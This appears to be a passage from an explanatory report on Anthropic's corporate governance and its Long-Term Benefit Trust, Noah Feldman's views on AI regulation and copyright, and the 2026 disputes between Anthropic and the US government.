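On paper, OpenAI's new structure is stronger in some respects, because Anthropic's Trust can't halt a release and no attorney general has similar power over Anthropic. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms, and both have money at stake. OpenAI's weakness is that the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when the new structure began, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. Anthropic's trustees are at least different people from its directors.

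### Could shareholders switch the Trust off?

The best-known objection to the Trust concerns the failsafe. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the size of the required supermajority. If a few big investors could reach that threshold, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors approved of how they used it.

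The obvious candidates were Amazon and Google, which had invested about $6 billion between them. Israel replied in TIME that neither owned voting shares, so neither would count towards a supermajority. Stein-Perlman then got Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and found voting thresholds for changes to the Trust. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he called the absence of anything bad "a small positive update", but said his concerns still stood in some form.

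Anthropic later rewrote the charter. In October 2026, loops found no clause in the current version that let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict which directors the Trust can choose.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, called the offering the biggest initial public offering ever. Anthropic's prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), disclosed two new classes of stock that affect the Trust. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Other employees receive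 Class E stock, which votes only on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

This largely answers the original worry about investors. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google still have no votes and that public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes. But if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff have a formal way to defeat the trustees, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated the board by threatening to leave.

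How much this matters depends on who seems likely to abandon the mission. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped" to protect the mission, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If the danger is impatient investors, it makes sense to trust founders and employees with an override. The Trust is less useful if the founders come to believe they must release a risky model to keep up with competitors.

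The balance will shift if the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share never expires. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for anyone to take over the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

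### Whom do the Trust's directors serve?

When investors and clients asked in November 2023 whether to expect a similar crisis at Anthropic, Israel told them it could not happen. One of his reasons was that the directors elected by the Trust owe shareholders the same fiduciary duties as the other directors. TIME concluded from the same fact that these directors would face similar incentives to the rest of the board, which limits the Trust's influence.

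Both points are partly right. Fiduciary duty does not protect a chief executive from being fired, since choosing one is the board's job. A PBC's directors may also count safety among their reasons, so a majority elected by the Trust could legally dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But those directors would have to defend the decision as a fair balance of interests, including shareholders', which OpenAI's directors did not have to do in 2023. They would also depend on the trustees for re-election, which is the main reason to expect them to behave differently from directors whom investors choose.

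### The Trust's record so far

The Trust has been slow to use its power. It elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. It was due to control a majority of board seats by that November, but the directors it elected did not form a majority until April 2026, when it elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kreps resigned a month later.

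His seat was still empty in early October 2026, according to loops. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Because the chief executive breaks ties, the Trust gave up its working majority for as long as it left the seat empty.

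Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations, a job Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's control of most board seats makes it a "controlled company". A structure meant to check management has therefore given a manager a larger role in choosing directors, although the Trust still decides whom to elect to the board seats it controls.

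The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Only one of the first five remains, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat was vacant when Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The first group included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, but no current trustee made a career in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

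The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees own no shares, but Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a further reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no sign that such a hope influenced Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove the doubt.

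### Can any company structure be enough?

Feldman was hopeful but cautious about the Trust. "Nothing exactly like this has been tried, to my knowledge," he told TIME, adding that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work". He said that a tremendous amount of thought had gone into the Trust's design and that he had great hopes for it. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold out as an example to others.

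*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues more broadly against relying on either company's structure. It says that a company founded to serve a mission tends to drift towards profit because it depends on people with a financial stake in its success, such as large investors and skilled employees. OpenAI's crisis fits this well, since those groups brought Altman back.

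Anthropic's experience fits it less neatly. In 2024 Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, a research nonprofit, predicted that the company would face a painful choice when it needed more money and might have to accept a big technology company's terms. Anthropic has since raised enormous sums without giving Amazon or Google a vote. But the fundraising diluted the founders' stakes, leaving Dario Amodei with only about 2% of the company, and they took the Class F share to keep control. The need for capital changed how Anthropic is governed, but it strengthened the founders, not the investors.

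No one outside Anthropic has yet seen the Trust stop the company from doing something profitable. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic says its mission and commercial success do not conflict in most everyday decisions, so the Trust could work well for years without facing that test.

Colson thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but still called both "extremely illegitimate" as ways to govern AI that matches human abilities. Better drafting would not answer this objection, because the people affected by such AI would still have no say in choosing the trustees. Toner and McCauley drew a similar conclusion from their time on OpenAI's board. They wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments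 had to play an active part.

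## What does Feldman think government and the courts should do about AI?

Feldman (2023) asked in *Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated* who should regulate AI and, if government should, which part of it and how. The Bloomberg Opinion column appeared on 2 April, five months before Anthropic announced the Trust and less than two weeks after prominent researchers and executives had called for a pause in AI development. It also ran in the Minnesota Star Tribune as *How to regulate AI?* (2023). Feldman predicted in passing that no pause would happen, but he expected regulation because every technology with a comparable power to transform society had come under rules of some kind.

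Feldman left industry self-regulation for a later column and disclosed that he advised several companies involved in AI, including Meta. Those companies had an interest in what government and the courts do about AI, though they would not have welcomed all of his views.

### If AI threatens human survival

Feldman started with the worst case, citing a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which nearly half of those who replied saw at least a 10% chance that AI would eventually lead to something as bad as human extinction. He found the results striking, though he noted that only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied, that the most worried may have been the most likely to reply, and that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at zero.

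His model for this case is nuclear weapons. Nobody can raise venture capital to make missiles and sell them to anyone. Governments control the weapons and try to stop other governments from getting them. Private investors help fund nuclear power, but governments decide when, where and how companies may use it.

Feldman reasoned that every government, democratic or not, exists to protect its citizens, so governments would take de facto control of AI companies if they saw a "credible, proximate existential threat" in AI. The companies would become like arms makers, with heavy regulation, security-cleared scientists and government contracts. Some governments might nationalise them or ban the research.

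Feldman wrote that anyone who finds this outcome very unlikely probably does not believe "on some level" that AI poses a meaningful risk of extinction. The only other explanation he considered was that they expect AI companies to become too powerful for governments to take over. He called this expectation a fantasy, because companies are made up of people and governments can imprison people.

This leaves out the simpler possibility that the danger is real and governments fail to act on it. Feldman draws a conclusion about what the reader believes from a premise about what governments believe, and the two can differ. Someone might put the risk at 10% and expect officials to put it at zero. Officials might also accept the risk but think it decades away, or worry more about a rival country getting powerful AI first.

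The last of these fits Feldman's own example. The American government kept nuclear weapons out of private hands but also built tens of thousands of them, so state control of a dangerous technology does not necessarily make it less dangerous. It was also easier for the government to take control of nuclear weapons than it would be with AI, because the government had built the first bomb itself. Today's AI was developed by companies, and they have customers who depend on it.

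Feldman's inference is stronger when applied to governments than to readers. If ministers say that AI could end humanity and then leave AI to the market, it is fair to wonder whether they mean it. His argument is plausible as a prediction about a government that is already convinced of the risk, but we can't use it to judge who is sincere about that risk.

### Tools short of control

Feldman thought milder regulation would be possible if AI could do a lot of harm without threatening human survival. He went through four kinds, starting with criminal law, which can send people to prison for outcomes that society considers sufficiently wrong. He could easily imagine criminal liability for someone who uses AI to commit fraud or stalk people, and he could also imagine laws that applied to the maker of the harmful AI.

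Civil penalties deter companies through fines, and some already apply to AI. A company whose AI discriminates by race or sex may be breaking existing law, and legislators could easily add more specific statutes. Feldman concluded that every form of regulation has "noteworthy flaws", but he did not say what they were for civil or criminal penalties. One flaw of criminal penalties is that prosecutors usually have to prove what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard when a model does something its makers did not foresee.

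Feldman considered an expert agency for AI, which Congress could create on the model of the Food and Drug Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. It would have the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to enforce them. But an industry can capture its regulator, and he thought the risk was especially great where the only qualified regulators might come from the industry itself. Opponents of the industry can also put pressure on an agency, including associations of workers who fear that AI will take their jobs. Agencies also bring bureaucracy and waste. Even so, he thought a field as complex as AI might do better under an agency than under direct control by Congress.

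Feldman wrote that Congress could create a federal AI agency, but he did not propose one. He gave reasons for and against it and concluded that all these forms of regulation "may be necessary".

Feldman called lawsuits the lightest form of regulation. American tort law requires the maker or seller of a technology to take reasonable care but doesn't define exactly what that involves. The company has to weigh costs against benefits and spend a reasonable amount on preventing foreseeable harm. "Then we second-guess the hell out of them," he wrote. If a court finds that the company got it wrong, the damages can put it out of business. His example was Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which several state governments were then poised to take over.

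The advantage is that private companies bear the cost of the risks they create, so investors have to price in those risks beforehand. Investors don't love this, but bankruptcy law and limited liability give them some protection, which Feldman counted as a strength of the system. He noted that other countries have chosen more regulation in advance and less liability afterwards.

However, the protection is a weakness for the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its value. Lawsuits also come after the damage. They suit the moderate harms for which Feldman suggested them, but it may be hard to tell in advance whether a harm will be moderate or extreme.

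Feldman discussed government rules again in May 2024, at a Harvard Business School conference where speakers urged companies not to wait for regulators to catch up. Harvard Magazine's *Proactive AI Policy* (2024) quoted his advice that companies should disclose things that go wrong and practise internal transparency to prepare for "when the government starts to mandate transparency". The word "when" suggests that he expected such rules.

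### The government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

Three years after the column, the US government began to treat an AI company somewhat as Feldman had predicted, but mostly for other reasons.

The first clash was over a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025 and was the first AI company to have its technology running across the military's classified networks, according to Washington Monthly's *The Pentagon's Orwellian Case Against Anthropic* (2026). The company refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human making the final decision. The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

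Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. If it refused, according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, he threatened to cancel the contract, declare the company a supply chain risk, or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. After the talks failed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Hegseth chose the supply chain designation. The Pentagon confirmed it in letters dated 3 March. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had never before used this label against an American company, and that Congress had written the two statutes behind it to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

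Feldman had pictured the state taking over to protect its citizens from AI, but in this dispute Anthropic was the more cautious party, and the government showed little sign of fearing catastrophe. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes, including ones that Anthropic thought too dangerous. AEI, a conservative think tank, described the military's case as a need for the best available tools now that AI has become basic to defence. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* called the designation "apparent retaliation for a failed contract negotiation". The threats also contradicted each other, since a government that really thought Claude endangered its systems would hardly consider forcing Anthropic to supply it.

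Anthropic filed two lawsuits. Its main free-speech claim was that the government had punished it for what it said about AI safety. According to The Nation (2026), a recent Supreme Court case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, would help Anthropic. The justices unanimously sided with the NRA, which had accused a New York official of pressing banks and insurers to drop it. The parallel is imperfect because the Pentagon was also Anthropic's customer, and customers may normally stop buying. But the designation and the order to all agencies went well beyond ending one contract.

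Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, suggested a further claim based on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not compel a designer to create websites for same-sex weddings. Özden argued that the Pentagon was similarly trying to compel Anthropic to create something it objected to, namely new versions of Claude that would assist with surveillance and autonomous weapons. To accept this argument, a court would have to treat building a model as a kind of expression, which is more contestable than protecting what a company says in public.

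On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, in an opinion that the newsletter *AI #162* called "scathing". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Is a Test of Control* (2026) says the order largely blocked the government's action. It also says neither side had quite the right answer on who should control AI. A preliminary injunction lasts only while a case continues, so the order did not settle the law. But it exposes a gap in Feldman's column. He dismissed the idea that AI companies could become too powerful for a government to take over, but did not consider that a company might resist in court.

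The second clash came closer to his prediction. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on them and Anthropic shut off access to both. Mike Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic had described models of this class as very good at finding security flaws in software, so it offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted and gave the public Fable 5, which had extra guardrails. A jailbreak could give anyone the abilities those guardrails were meant to block.

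In this case the government seems to have feared real harm, probably from hackers, although its earlier quarrel with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. But hacking is a much smaller danger than human extinction. The government allowed Anthropic to restore the models on 1 July, after 19 days, which it would not have done if it had thought the models might destroy the country.

Meanwhile, an executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice.

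This is milder than the takeover Feldman described, and its effect looks more like that of the supervision he thought an agency could provide, but Congress did not design it. Duffy wrote in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Congress "remains largely absent" from the Pentagon dispute, although by June *AI #173* was reporting moves in Congress to limit abuse of the process. An agency created by statute would normally have to publish its rules, hear objections and defend its decisions in court. Under an informal system, a company may not know what officials will object to until they do. Feldman's scale measures how severe regulation is, and the events of 2026 suggest that whether the government has to follow rules of its own matters at least as much.

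### Should AI companies pay for the news?

In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by using its articles in their AI systems. Within days, Feldman (2023) argued in *The New York Times has an edge in suit against OpenAI* that AI companies should have to pay for the journalism they use.

The case depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Feldman explained that courts weigh four factors. They favor educational and nonprofit uses, and they protect creative work more than technical writing or news. They also consider how much someone copied and how central that part was to the original. The fourth factor is whether the copying will harm the present or future market for the work, which he thought was perhaps the most important factor for the *Times*.

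Feldman expected the defendants to argue that a language model learns from articles rather than copying them. He granted that this argument had some merit, since he can read a *Times* article, learn from it, and write a column on the same topic without infringing copyright. He also expected them to argue that news consists of facts, which deserve less protection than creative work.

But he thought they would struggle to answer the point about the market. A language model could not gather new facts, so someone else had to find, check and publish them, which is expensive. Readers also need the news to come from an institution with a reputation to protect. If a chatbot provides the same information more cheaply, a reader may sensibly cancel a subscription, but if every reader does so, there will be no *Times* left for the chatbot to learn from. AI companies therefore need news organisations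 to stay in business. Each company would still prefer that someone else paid for them, which is a reason to make payment compulsory.

Feldman recognised that courts can most easily punish literal copying, and that the *Times* has a weaker case when a model summarises an article in different words. Yet such summaries could destroy the newspaper's business just as effectively. He wanted courts to consider the public interest in a free press when applying fair use, and said that Congress would have to act if the courts got it wrong. Despite the headline, he did not predict that the *Times* would win.

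The argument does not obviously benefit the companies Feldman has advised, since authors have sued both Meta and Anthropic over AI training. But he writes for a news organisation, which gives him a stake on the authors' side.

The main problem with Feldman's position is that copyright has never protected facts. A rival newspaper may report a *Times* scoop in its own words, even if the *Times* loses readers as a result. If the harm comes from the free spread of facts, copyright law does not exist to prevent it, and Feldman's reasoning supports a new law better than it supports the lawsuit.

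In *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann*, Sag objects to the idea that AI companies must license everything they train on. Some copying never shows readers the original wording, as when Google scanned books to make them searchable. Authors argued that such copying harmed them because they could have charged for it. Courts rejected this as circular, since the lost fee counts as a harm only if the law already entitles authors to it. Sag's objection weakens a claim for lost training fees more than it weakens Feldman's argument, because Feldman mainly worries that the *Times* will lose its subscribers.

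In June 2025, two federal judges in California reached different views on this question within days of each other. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair, as Fortune's *AI training is fair use, federal judge rules* (2025) reported. He also held that Anthropic broke the law by downloading pirated books to keep permanently, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* reports that Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

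Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, in a suit by authors against Meta, but his reasoning was closer to Feldman's. He thought harm to the market could outweigh even a transformative purpose. He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. That undercuts the comparison with human learning that Feldman had expected the defendants to make. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) disagreed with Chhabria on the grounds that AI has so far tended to enhance human efforts to research and create, not replace them.

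Neither ruling decides the question Feldman raised. Chhabria was concerned about a flood of new books competing with old ones, whereas Feldman feared that summaries would replace the newspaper they came from. Much of that damage would come from a chatbot's answers about current news, so a court could find training lawful and still rule against the answers.

The US government has since sided with the AI companies, filing a statement in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in September 2026 that supported the view that training is fair use. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), who represents plaintiffs in eight similar suits, counted 142 such cases in the United States. The statement does not bind the court, but it makes Feldman's fallback less promising, because a law requiring AI companies to pay would normally need the president's signature.
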